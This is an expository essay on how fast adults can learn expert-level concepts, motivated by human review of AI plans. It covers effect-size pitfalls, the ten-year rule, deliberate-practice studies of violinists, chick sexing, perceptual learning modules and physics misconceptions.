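# How fast adults can acquire expert-level concepts

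## What counts as learning an expert's concept, and how speed is measured

Adults usually need years of work in a field to match its experienced practitioners. Researchers in accelerated learning study how far training can shorten that time. Much of their work has been for schools, industry and the armed forces, which want people ready for a job sooner. The speed of learning also matters for overseeing advanced AI, because a human reviewer may have to approve or reject an AI system's plan that is based on ideas the reviewer has never met. The reviewer could trust the plan blindly, reject everything unfamiliar, or learn the ideas first. Whether learning them is realistic depends on how long it takes.

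Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach grandmasters ideas that were in the machine's set but not the human one. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts. So a reviewer who lacks the concepts could follow every step of a plan and still miss the reason for it.

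### What a concept is

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps someone solve a task and "unit" means that nothing irrelevant remains in it. In their example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. To measure learning under this definition, researchers can choose a learner who does badly on tasks that need the concept, teach it through examples, and then test the learner on new examples. Scores can also rise because any practice helps, so the measurement needs a control. When their student was another neural network, Schut and colleagues also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The network improved much less on the concept with random positions than with positions chosen to illustrate it.

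For human learners, a concept is a unit of knowledge that lets a person sort, predict or decide in cases they have not seen before. Reciting its definition doesn't count as learning it. In *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a review of training research for the US Air Force, Hoffman and Feltovich (2010) distinguish between memorising a concept's definition, understanding the concept by comparing it with related ones, and learning to sort examples from non-examples.

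### Recognising, performing and being an expert

A trainee weather forecaster who can pick out a storm pattern on satellite images she has never seen has learned a concept. She can't yet produce a forecast that a pilot should rely on, because that takes many concepts and the judgement to combine them during a working shift. Hoffman and Feltovich call someone who has reached that level a journeyman, the medieval guilds' word for a worker who can do a day's work unsupervised. Experts are rarer, and are journeymen who make uncommonly accurate judgements, are highly regarded by their peers, and can deal with certain rare or tough cases.

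At a US Navy forecasting facility, apprentices mostly extrapolated from the previous weather and relied on computer models. Experts began by formulating the problem of the day and built a mental model to guide their search for data. Hoffman and Feltovich cite estimates that an expert holds about 50,000 concepts, many of them small patterns such as a familiar arrangement of chess pieces. At an hour each, these would take 25 years of full-time study, so experts must learn most of them faster than that, or several at a time. Teaching someone one concept, or even twenty, is a much smaller task than making them an expert.

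Studies often fail to distinguish these achievements. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, complains that researchers describe graduate students and people with a few years on the job as experts. Ten years of experience doesn't establish expertise either, since a person can reach journeyman level and stay there. Hoffman wants at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career history, professional standing, measured performance, whether colleagues turn to the person for help, and detailed study of what the person knows.

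A training course that ends with a single exam can't show that much, but it can show expert-level performance, meaning that the learners matched experienced practitioners on a stated test. This may be enough for a reviewer if the test resembles the plans under review. However, an ordinary exam may leave out rare cases in which a plan could go wrong without the reviewer noticing.

### Three ways to report speed

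The simplest measure of speed is the time a learner takes to reach a fixed standard. For expertise, the familiar figure is ten years, or 10,000 hours. Ten years in a full-time job is about 20,000 hours, so the two figures agree only if a typical worker spends about half of that time on the core task, as Hoffman and Feltovich suppose. Comparing a course with a career therefore requires counting hours of practice in both. It also requires using the same standard for both, because "accelerated learning" can mean getting people to the usual minimum level sooner or getting them to a high level sooner, and a course might do only one of these.

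Researchers often fix the time instead. They teach one group for, say, three weeks, test it alongside a comparison group, and report an effect size:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average of taught group} - \text{average of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the comparison group averages 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and the taught group averages 74, the effect size is 0.4. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average taught learner then stands at about the 66th percentile of the comparison group. An average of 90 would give an effect size of 2 and put that learner at about the 98th percentile. Benjamin Bloom reported this "two-sigma" benefit for one-to-one tutoring in 1984. Most effects in schools are far smaller. Across the 747 randomised trials of education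 programmes collected in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020), the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10.

Speed can also be expressed as the number of years of job experience that a short course matches. Fletcher (2017), in *About this Workshop*, reports such results for the Digital Tutor, teaching software for Navy information-technology trainees that grew out of a challenge from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. After 16 weeks with the software, 12 trainees averaged 132 points on troubleshooting exercises, compared with 70 for 12 Navy technicians who had an average of 9.6 years' experience.

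This result represents more than nine years of learning in 16 weeks only if the technicians kept improving through all those years. If they had levelled off after two, "better than 9.6 years" and "better than two years" would describe the same score. The comparison also depends on the test. On a written knowledge test the experienced technicians averaged 105 points, below the 133 of trainees from a conventional 35-week course, although in troubleshooting they beat those same trainees by 70 to about 50. The classroom course is therefore worth more than nine years in the fleet if measured by the written test, but less if measured by troubleshooting.

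### Why an effect size is not a speed

The formula for effect size doesn't include time, so an effect size of 0.4 could come from four hours of teaching or four hundred. Dividing by the hours gives a comparable measure of speed only if a standard deviation stands for the same amount of learning everywhere, and it doesn't. In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007) measured how much American pupils' reading scores grow in an ordinary year. (This Bloom is Howard, not Benjamin.) Scores grew by 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, but by only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth grade. An effect of 0.2 therefore equals about seven weeks of ordinary growth for the youngest children and more than three years for the oldest.

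For the oldest pupils the conversion can break down, because it means dividing by a number close to zero. John Pane and Matthew Baird, in RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), describe a programme with an effect of −0.20 on eleventh-grade reading. One conversion method turned this into +37 years of learning and another into −276. The +37 represented a loss despite its sign, because pupils had lost in one year what the comparison pupils would have taken 37 years to lose. Of four ways to translate an effect size, Pane and Baird rated percentiles best and years of learning worst.

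Researchers at the University at Buffalo have proposed a "time-indexed" effect size that allows for different rates of growth at different ages. Calculating it requires a record of normal growth, which exists for schoolchildren but which researchers would first have to compile for most adult occupations. Experienced adults may resemble the twelfth-graders. If their scores barely change from year to year, even a modest gain from training will convert into many years of normal growth.

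### How the same teaching can look fast or slow

Hill and colleagues also sorted randomised studies in elementary schools by type of test. The mean effect was 0.07 on standardised tests of a broad subject, 0.23 on standardised tests of a narrow topic, and 0.44 on specialised tests that researchers had developed for the programme. The programmes and pupils may also have differed, so the type of test may not explain the whole gap. But a 1982 review cited in Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, in Education Next, also found that tutoring had a larger average effect on narrow tests (0.84) than on broad ones (0.27).

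Narrow tests are useful for finding out whether somebody has learned one concept. A broad exam does this poorly, because the concept may come up in only one item out of fifty. But a narrow test result isn't evidence that the learner can do the job. The test also has to use new cases, because learners could otherwise pass by remembering ones they have already seen.

The choice of comparison group can change the result just as much. Digital Tutor trainees had an effect size of 4.19 in troubleshooting against the experienced technicians and 7.98 against graduates of the conventional course. They led the technicians by 62 points and the graduates by 83, which is only a third more. The effect size nearly doubled because the graduates' scores also lay closer together, and the effect size is the lead divided by the spread of scores. A gain may also just reflect how poor the earlier course was. Hoffman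 and Feltovich note that trainers can always accelerate learning by improving a plainly deficient course, and they set that kind of acceleration aside.

Von Hippel points out that large effects are easier to obtain with beginners, and part of the reason is how effect sizes are calculated. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examined early reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries. One extra word read per minute equalled between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study. The figure tended to be higher where more of the comparison children couldn't read a single word, because many scores of zero make the spread small, and each extra word is then a larger fraction of a standard deviation. Adults who had never heard of a topic would probably also score close together at the bottom of a test.

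### Transfer and retention

Transfer is the use of what someone has learned on problems that differ from those in training. Retention is how much of that learning remains after a period without use. Hoffman and Feltovich separate the two because many researchers call it transfer when learners have only repeated much the same task later. Transfer can fail where an outsider would expect it. For example, expert livestock judges' skill at judging swine did not carry over to cattle. People can also benefit from transfer without noticing it. American drivers in Britain talked mostly about how hard the switch was, but measurements of their driving showed that their experience at home had helped.

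Skills can decay significantly within days or weeks. The best predictor of how much skill a person retains after a break is how well they performed before it, including any practice beyond their first success. Ending training as soon as learners pass may save hours, but they may later lose the skill.

### Questions to put to each case

Kraft lists questions to ask when reading a study, with a note on what to expect from each answer. Readers need a similar list for claims about fast adult learning.

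- Who learned? People whom researchers picked because they seemed likely to benefit tend to show larger effects than a mixed group.
- What did they learn? It could be one concept, a single task or most of a job.
- In how many hours? The count should cover practice and homework as well as lessons. Dropouts and refusals matter too: in one tutoring programme that Kraft describes, the effect was 0.23 for pupils who received the tutoring and 0.13 across everyone who got the offer, because only 41 percent took it up.
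- From whom? An exceptional teacher may be hard to copy. The US Department of Education once funded 67 programmes on the strength of earlier success, and 12 of them produced significant gains at larger scale.
- Against whom? Untaught people, graduates of the usual course and working practitioners set very different bars.
- Tested how? The cases may be new or familiar from the lessons, and they may cover one idea or the range of the work.
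- Retained how long? A reviewer may need a concept months after learning it, and a test on the last day of a course can't show whether it will still be there.

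## Chess masters, violinists and the ten-year rule

The ten-year figure comes mainly from chess. In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote that nobody had become a grandmaster, the game's highest title, with less than about a decade of intense preparation. They guessed that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. Bryan and Harter had made a similar claim about telegraph operators in 1899, but later psychologists mostly built on the chess paper. Ericsson (2006) recounts in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* that some of them began to count anyone with more than ten years in a field as an expert.

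The ten-year rule looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach adults a new idea in a few weeks. Whether it applies to a single idea depends on how experts spend the ten years, which Simon and Chase had a theory about.

### What a chess master has learned

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied three players, from a novice to a master. In one task the players copied a position that stayed in view, and in the other they rebuilt a position from memory after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon used the players' glances back at the original and their long pauses during recall to work out which pieces a player had taken in together. They called each group a chunk. A castled king with the pawns in front of it might be one chunk.

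Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, even after a brief look. When experimenters scatter the pieces at random, most of that advantage disappears, so masters can't simply have better memories in general. Simon and Chase proposed that a master recognises familiar patterns, or chunks, and that recognising one brings a suitable move to mind. Simon and Gilmartin simulated recall on a computer and estimated that expertise requires between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, a range that later writers usually reduce to a single figure of 50,000. Simon and Chase compared this store to the vocabulary of an adult native speaker, which also takes about a decade to build up.

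On this theory the ten years are the result of a simple sum:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{patterns} \times \text{hours per pattern}}{\text{hours of practice per year}}$$

A player who practises for 1,000 hours a year, or a little under three hours a day, reaches 10,000 hours after ten years. If the player has learned 50,000 patterns by then, they have learned an average of about 14 new patterns a day, or one for every 12 minutes of practice.

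The figure of 12 minutes per pattern comes from dividing one rough estimate by another, not from timing chess players. It also spreads the time for playing games, forgetting and relearning evenly over all the patterns. The original ranges allow anything from six minutes per pattern (100,000 patterns in 10,000 hours) to five hours (10,000 patterns in 50,000 hours), but even five hours is far less than ten years.

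A chunk is smaller than a concept. Later simulations supported the figure of 50,000, but the same research showed that players recall a position less well when experimenters replace it with its mirror image. This implies that a chunk is a particular pattern on particular squares, so the same formation on the other side of the board is a different chunk. A player who understands why a pawn with no neighbours is weak can use the idea anywhere on the board, so the concept may draw on many chunks. If it drew on 100, at 12 minutes each, a beginner would need 20 hours to learn it. The figure of 100 is invented, but it would have to be far larger for one concept to take years.

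### How fixed the ten years are

Individual players varied a good deal in how long they took. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in about nine years. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) cites figures from Krogius in which chess players who learned the rules after age 11 took 11.7 years to reach international master level, while those who began younger took 16.5. Years since the first game are therefore a poor measure of how much someone has studied, since a child may not study seriously until some time after learning the rules.

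Hayes found a longer delay among composers, who took an average of about 20 years from the start of their musical studies to produce their first outstanding piece. Starting in early childhood doesn't explain the delay, because those who started after age ten took 21.5 years, compared with 16.5 for those who started before six. Producing an outstanding piece is a much higher standard than being able to compose.

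In his 2006 chapter, Ericsson concedes that there is nothing magical about ten years. Elite musicians need closer to 20 or 30. Basketball players around seven feet tall have reached the highest professional ranks in about six years, and memory experts have reached the highest level in the world after less than two years of training. People also reach world-class level sooner in activities with no history of organised international competition. This suggests that much of the time is spent catching up with rivals who have already trained for years, and that ten years is not how long a brain needs to master something difficult.

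Hours of practice vary even more than years. In Gobet and Campitelli's 2007 survey of chess players in Argentina, those at master level had practised for anything from slightly more than 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. Macnamara (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, cites this spread as evidence that practice isn't the only thing that matters. Campitelli, who played and coached in Argentina, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* that many people who practised much less than he did reached much higher levels. Master is a lower level than grandmaster, so 3,000 hours doesn't contradict Simon and Chase. It appears to be close to a minimum, because every master in the survey had practised at least that much.

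### The Berlin violinists

Years in a job don't guarantee improvement. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with around ten years' experience whose performance rose by between 58 and 97 percent over 20 weeks once a bonus scheme rewarded it, so they had evidently been working well below their limits. The researchers thought the amount of experience predicted skill poorly because most experience isn't designed to teach anything. They proposed counting deliberate practice instead, meaning exercises that a teacher designs to improve a learner's performance and that the learner repeats with full concentration and feedback. For example, in a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, of which perhaps one or two test a particular weakness. With a pitcher to practise against, the same batter could work on that weakness through several hundred pitches.

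To test the idea, they asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin which violin students might become international soloists, and recruited ten of them as the "best" group. They added ten good students from the same department, and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained future teachers. The groups matched in age and sex. The students were 23 on average, had started at about eight, and had all practiced for at least ten years, so the ten-year rule couldn't explain why some played better than others.

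Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week. By age 18, the best group had accumulated an average of 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By age 20, the averages were more than 10,000, about 7,800 and about 4,600. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that skill corresponded completely to accumulated practice and rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports.

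The Berlin data don't support the 10,000-hour rule, the idea that 10,000 hours of practice make someone an expert. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) made the results famous in that form. The 10,000 figure was one group's average at age 20, before its students had begun their careers as soloists. Ericsson and colleagues also called all three groups experts, including the future teachers, who had practiced less than half as many hours.

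The hours also came from memory, and the violinists tended to overestimate. The two better groups estimated their current solo practice at 29.8 hours a week but recorded only 24.3 in their diaries. The future teachers estimated 13.4 hours and recorded 9.3. If the best group overestimated their earlier practice in the same proportion, their 10,000 hours would be nearer 8,000.

The diaries also help explain why expertise takes so many years. The better violinists practised alone for about 3.5 hours a day, in sessions averaging 80 minutes, and took more naps than the future teachers. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies that found essentially no benefit from practising for more than four hours a day, and reduced benefit beyond two. At four hours every day of the year, 10,000 hours takes nearly seven years, and the 3,000 hours that the quickest chess masters needed takes about two. At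 the same daily limit, a person who needed 20 hours to learn one concept would finish within a week.

### Repeating the study in Cleveland

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 13 violinists in each of three groups. The best and good groups studied at the Cleveland Institute of Music, and the less accomplished group studied in the music department of Case Western Reserve University. Nothing in the Berlin paper indicates that its interviewers did not know each student's group, and they had told the students the purpose of the study. In Cleveland, neither the interviewers nor the violinists had this information, and Macnamara and Maitra registered their analysis before they saw the data.

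| Average hours of solo practice | Berlin, by age 18 | Cleveland, by age 18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished group | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The least accomplished group had again practised much less than the others. But the best violinists had practised slightly less than the good ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. By age 20, both groups averaged more than 10,000 hours. Individual totals varied widely. One of the best violinists had practised for only 3,978 hours by age 18, while one of the good ones had practised for 21,268.

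Researchers usually summarise such results by the share of variance in skill that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between hours and skill. A correlation of 0.51, for example, corresponds to 26 percent. Practice explained 26 percent of the variance in Cleveland and 48 percent in Berlin. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from combining the two better groups and comparing them with the future teachers, whereas the Cleveland analysis kept all three groups separate. The difference in practice between the best and good groups in Berlin did not reappear in Cleveland, which is a clearer sign that the original conclusion was too strong.

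Both studies included too few violinists to settle much. The Cleveland students had also succeeded in far more competitions than the Berlin students, and Macnamara and Maitra suggest that practice may distinguish people less well at higher levels of skill. Their finding still conflicts with the 1993 paper's claim that somebody with less accumulated practice can't catch up with the best, because some of the best Cleveland players had done so.

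### What counts as deliberate practice

The argument began before the Cleveland study. In 2014 Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people. Practice explained 12 percent of the variance in performance overall, but the share differed sharply between fields.

| Field | Results combined | People | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
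| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | 0.05 | Under 1% |

Professions are the closest match to reviewing an AI's plans, but the evidence on them is the weakest, with only seven results from 321 people. The differences between predictable and unpredictable activities may be more informative. Practice explained 24 percent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. It also explained 20 percent when people recalled their hours in an interview, but only 5 percent when they or a computer kept a log. Logs should be more accurate, although the studies that used them may have differed in other ways.

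Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, defended the original definition of deliberate practice. The 1993 study had looked for the most effective training in music, where teachers instruct students individually and draw on centuries of knowledge about what works. Macnamara's team had included any activity they could interpret as deliberate practice. Many of those hours shouldn't count under the narrower definition, so the 2014 results would understate what the best kind of practice can do. In an unpublished manuscript, Ericsson argued for discarding studies in which no teacher supervised most of the practice, including several of his own.

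Macnamara and Maitra reply that Ericsson changed the definition to suit the argument. The Berlin interviewers had asked only about solitary practice, whether or not a teacher had designed it, and in 1998 Ericsson wrote that performers could design the exercises themselves. Macnamara and Maitra also tested the stricter definition by having the Cleveland violinists estimate just the practice that a teacher had designed for them. This practice explained 23 percent of the variance, no more than solitary practice did.

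They have the better case on consistency. But their test can't show how much a teacher adds, because every violinist in the study had taken lessons for years, and exercises the students devised themselves may have reflected what those teachers had taught them. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who had good teaching with people who didn't. Skill may also lead to practice. Robert Sternberg has pointed out that people tend to give up what they don't do well, in which case long hours are partly a sign of ability.

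The share of variance in skill that training explains doesn't measure how fast people learn. If every surgeon had trained for exactly ten years, training time would explain none of the differences in skill between them, even though none of them could have operated without it. Macnamara and Maitra regard it as indisputable that people need some form of experience to improve. They disagree with Ericsson about why some people end up better than others, and a small percentage in the table doesn't mean that anyone can learn the job quickly.

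### The very best performers

The most recent evidence concerns people far above conservatory level. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and the world's best chess players. They report that nearly 90 percent of people who were exceptional either in youth or as adults were not exceptional at both ages. In sport, 18 percent of international juniors went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28 percent of international adults had competed internationally as juniors. Only about one in eight of those who reached international level at either age did so at both.

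They also found that, among top adult performers, the better ones had often progressed more slowly at first. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, enough to expect a score of about 57 percent against them. At age 14, however, they had been 62 points behind. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes and other sports more, typically two over nine years. Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several fields helps people find one that suits them, makes them more adaptable learners, and lowers the risk of burnout or injury.

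The chess comparison involves only 24 players, but some of them had become grandmasters by age 14. Any of these who learned the rules after their fourth birthday took less than Simon and Chase's ten years to reach that level.

The 90 percent figure is compatible with a large advantage for elite juniors. Güllich and colleagues also calculate that international juniors are 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach international level as adults. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 young athletes are international juniors, and that 49 of them succeed as adults. If one in every 1,000 of the others succeeds, that adds 99 more, so about two thirds of the successful adults were not international juniors.

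Michel Nivard, whose criticism appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), raises a different objection to the claim about slower starts. He argues that in the population as a whole, people who perform better early also tend to perform better as adults, and that the link reverses only because the researchers studied only the elite. Selection can have this effect if early success helps people get into the sample. Suppose players stay in professional chess only if their early and adult performance, each marked out of 10, add up to at least 14. A player with an early mark of 9 can stay with an adult mark of 5, but one with an early mark of 5 needs a 9. Among those who remain, a weak start will tend to go with a strong finish, whether or not starting slowly helps.

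Güllich and colleagues considered the related problem that a link looks weaker when everyone in the sample scores near the top. They answered that this wouldn't explain the negative link they had found. Their answer is fair if adult performance alone decides who enters the sample, because a cut-off on adult scores normally shrinks a positive link without reversing it. It is less convincing where early results also help people get opportunities, as they do in sports academies and scientific careers. The data therefore don't show that practising less, or starting slowly, would make a given person better.

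*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, argues that elite samples are useful for studying how experts think but less useful for explaining how they became experts. The ten-year rule has the same weakness, because Simon and Chase looked at people who had become grandmasters and left out everyone who studied for ten years without becoming one.

### From elite rank to a single concept

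Even if mastery takes a decade, it doesn't follow that the ideas masters use take years to learn. Mastery is a rank, so it depends on how well other people perform, and that changes over time. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923, and two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play a concerto that is now part of the standard repertory. If better teaching helps all competitors equally, each of them learns any given skill sooner, but the standard rises too, so reaching the top could still take ten years.

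The ten years are also the time needed to acquire a whole repertoire, rather than a single concept. Ericsson, the researcher most associated with the ten-year rule, describes deliberate practice as a series of tasks that are just beyond what a learner can reliably do, but that the learner can master within hours. On this view, the ten years are a very long series of short lessons. Chunk theory leads to a similar picture for different reasons. Neither provides a measured time for learning one concept, and an average can hide a few ideas that take far longer than the rest.

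Poor training accounts for part of the time it takes to become an expert, though how much depends on the field. In the 13th century Roger Bacon argued that nobody could master mathematics in less than 30 to 40 years by the methods then available, which meant studying alone. High schools now teach roughly equivalent material. Morse code operators used to go long periods without improving, until Keller showed in 1958 that better training could avoid these plateaus. Such savings can't be expected in every field, because the violinists already had individual teachers and methods refined over centuries and still needed more than ten years.

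Most occupations have more room for improvement than violin playing. Ericsson cites research in which years of experience only weakly predicted job performance after the first two years, which suggests that people spend much of a ten-year career repeating what they can already do. Programmes that compress experience, such as the Navy's Digital Tutor, are meant to replace that routine with a concentrated series of difficult cases.

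A learner's background may still limit how fast they can learn a new concept. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas already knew a vast number of ordinary chess patterns, and a novice would have had to learn many of those first. Even when a new concept takes only hours to learn, it may make sense only to someone with ten years of practice.

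## Chick sexing and Newtonian mechanics: a fast concept and a slow one

Some concepts take far less or far more time to learn than the estimated 12 minutes for a chess pattern. People who knew nothing about poultry learned to tell male from female chicks in photographs after reading a single page. Physics students often still have a mistaken idea of force after a course in mechanics or more than a thousand practice problems.

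### One page on chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb doesn't appear until a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, the Japanese discovered how to tell the sexes apart within a day of hatching by looking at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at each bead for about half a second and sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy. The job was reputed to take years to learn. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim they often have no idea how they decide.

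Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the experts were looking at in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 published photographs. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that the male beads bulged outwards while the female ones were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Biederman had looked at the same photographs on and off for almost two decades without noticing this difference.

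They then had 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks sort the photographs into males and females. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and that it looks round like a ball in males and pointed or flat in females. Both groups sorted the same photographs again in a different order, without having learned which of their first answers were right.

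| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

The professionals had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, and the novices beat them by about two photographs out of 18. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the novices had learned the experts' cue. Before the novices read the sheet, their errors correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21). Afterwards, the two groups mostly had trouble with the same photographs (a correlation of 0.82).

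The 72 percent score doesn't accurately measure how well the professionals did their job. A poultry researcher had published the photographs to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common types. Weighting each photograph by how often its type occurs raises their score to 84 percent and the novices' to 90. With a live chick, professionals can also squeeze the bead to see how its shape changes. In one photograph, the angle made a female's hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong.

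The design leaves some doubt about the novices' score too. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it might work less well on others. The people who read the sheet were all from Santa Cruz and the rest were from Buffalo, although the two groups' similar first scores make this less of a worry.

The novices weren't ready to work in a hatchery, because they hadn't learned to handle the birds and 90 percent accuracy was too low. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. The professionals estimated that it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best performance, above 99 percent. They spent much of the later time learning extremely rare types,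 in which the usual difference is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types would speed up learning, but they did not test one.

None of the professionals remembered seeing a diagram of the difference during training. They had trained by sorting live birds while an expert checked their answers. The sheet might have shortened their first few months, but someone had to discover the rule before anyone could teach it in a minute.

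### Cues that are hard to put into words

Experts often can't reduce what they see to a rule. Philip Kellman, a psychologist at UCLA, has developed perceptual-learning modules for such cases. A module is software that shows the learner many short examples to classify quickly, and then reports how well the learner did.

*Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training* (Kellman and Kaiser, 1994) describes tests of two training modules. In one, people watched 20 seconds of film shot from a light aircraft and chose which of three places on a chart matched its position. Eight non-pilots worked through 180 of these problems in two 90-minute sessions. On their last 20 problems, they were more accurate than four pilots with 500 to 2,500 hours of flying experience had been on their first 20. In the other module, ten non-pilots spent about an hour working out what an aircraft was doing from pictures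 of its instruments. By the end, they were faster than four pilots had been at the start, and about as accurate.

The pilots were new to the modules too, and their response times fell by about 60 percent, much like the non-pilots', so some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the task. The pilots remained more accurate at navigation throughout, so three hours of training didn't make up for the non-pilots' lack of experience. Kellman and Kaiser did not test anyone in the air or check what people remembered later.

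Half of the non-pilots in the navigation study also received the kind of advice flying instructors give, such as to look for major highways and be wary of small roads. The advice made no reliable difference, although with only four people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In the chick experiment, by contrast, a written explanation produced the whole improvement.

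In 2020 Krasne, Stevens and colleagues described a later module, which taught medical students and junior doctors to read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), in *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*. The module contains 415 tracings covering 15 diagnoses. A diagnosis comes back sooner if the learner gets it wrong or answers slowly, and it drops out after three correct answers in a row, each within 15 seconds. Third-year medical students finished in an average of 88 minutes, and emergency doctors in their third year of residency in 46.

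The tests before and after training used tracings that the learners had not seen. *Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) reports that the third-year students' accuracy rose from 54 to 86 percent. Emergency residents in their second and third years had scored 76 percent before using the module. The students had therefore overtaken these doctors in training on common diagnoses and mostly clear examples, but this doesn't show that they matched experienced cardiologists. The 15-second limit was also about twice as long as three practising clinicians had needed.

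About a year later, the students scored 67 percent, compared with 58 percent for fourth-year students who had never used the module. Krasne and colleagues say the benefit faded very gradually, and base this on a line fitted to individual students' results, which falls by about 13 points a year. The average scores suggest a steeper decline, with students losing about 19 of the 32 points they had gained. Gains from ordinary teaching also fade. In *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills*, a randomised study of 203 medical students, a web tutorial raised the average score from 53 to 68 points. Among students tested again two to four weeks later, the average had dropped from 67 to 60.

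Krasne and colleagues had no comparison group that spent the same 88 minutes studying tracings another way, so their study can't separate the value of the module's design from that of extra practice. Kellman also holds patents on the method and founded a company that develops it.

### What a thousand problems leave unchanged

According to Newton, once a ball thrown upwards has left the hand, the only forces on it are gravity and air resistance. It keeps rising because it was already moving, and a moving object needs no force to keep it going. Forces change motion, by speeding things up, slowing them down or turning them. Many people believe instead that the throw puts a force into the ball, which carries it up until the force runs out.

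Students can learn to use Newton's equations without giving up the older idea. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who estimated they had solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, with an average of about 1,500. At ten minutes each, 1,500 problems would take 250 hours. The students could handle the formulas, but they still had many of the usual difficulties with basic mechanics, and the number of problems they had solved correlated little with how well they understood the concepts. Since everyone had solved at least 300, the study can't show whether the first few hundred helped.

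A student can often solve a textbook problem by choosing a formula and putting in the numbers. This gives practice in algebra, but a student who thinks that a thrown ball contains an upward force may still get the right answer and never discover the mistake. Only problems that require the concept are opportunities to learn it. A medical student who misreads a heart tracing, by contrast, usually gets the answer wrong and finds out within seconds.

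Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared ways of teaching mechanics in 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. The students took a multiple-choice test of concepts, either the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor, before and after the course. A beginner can understand the questions, and the wrong answers come from interviews with students. Hake measured each course by its normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

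$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100 - \text{pre}}$$

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores before and after the course. A class that goes from 40 to 60 percent gains 20 of the 60 points available, so its normalised gain is 0.33. A class that goes from 70 to 80 percent has the same normalised gain, because it gains 10 of the 30 points available. Among Hake's courses, those with higher starting scores tended to gain fewer points, but they did not tend to have higher or lower normalised gains.

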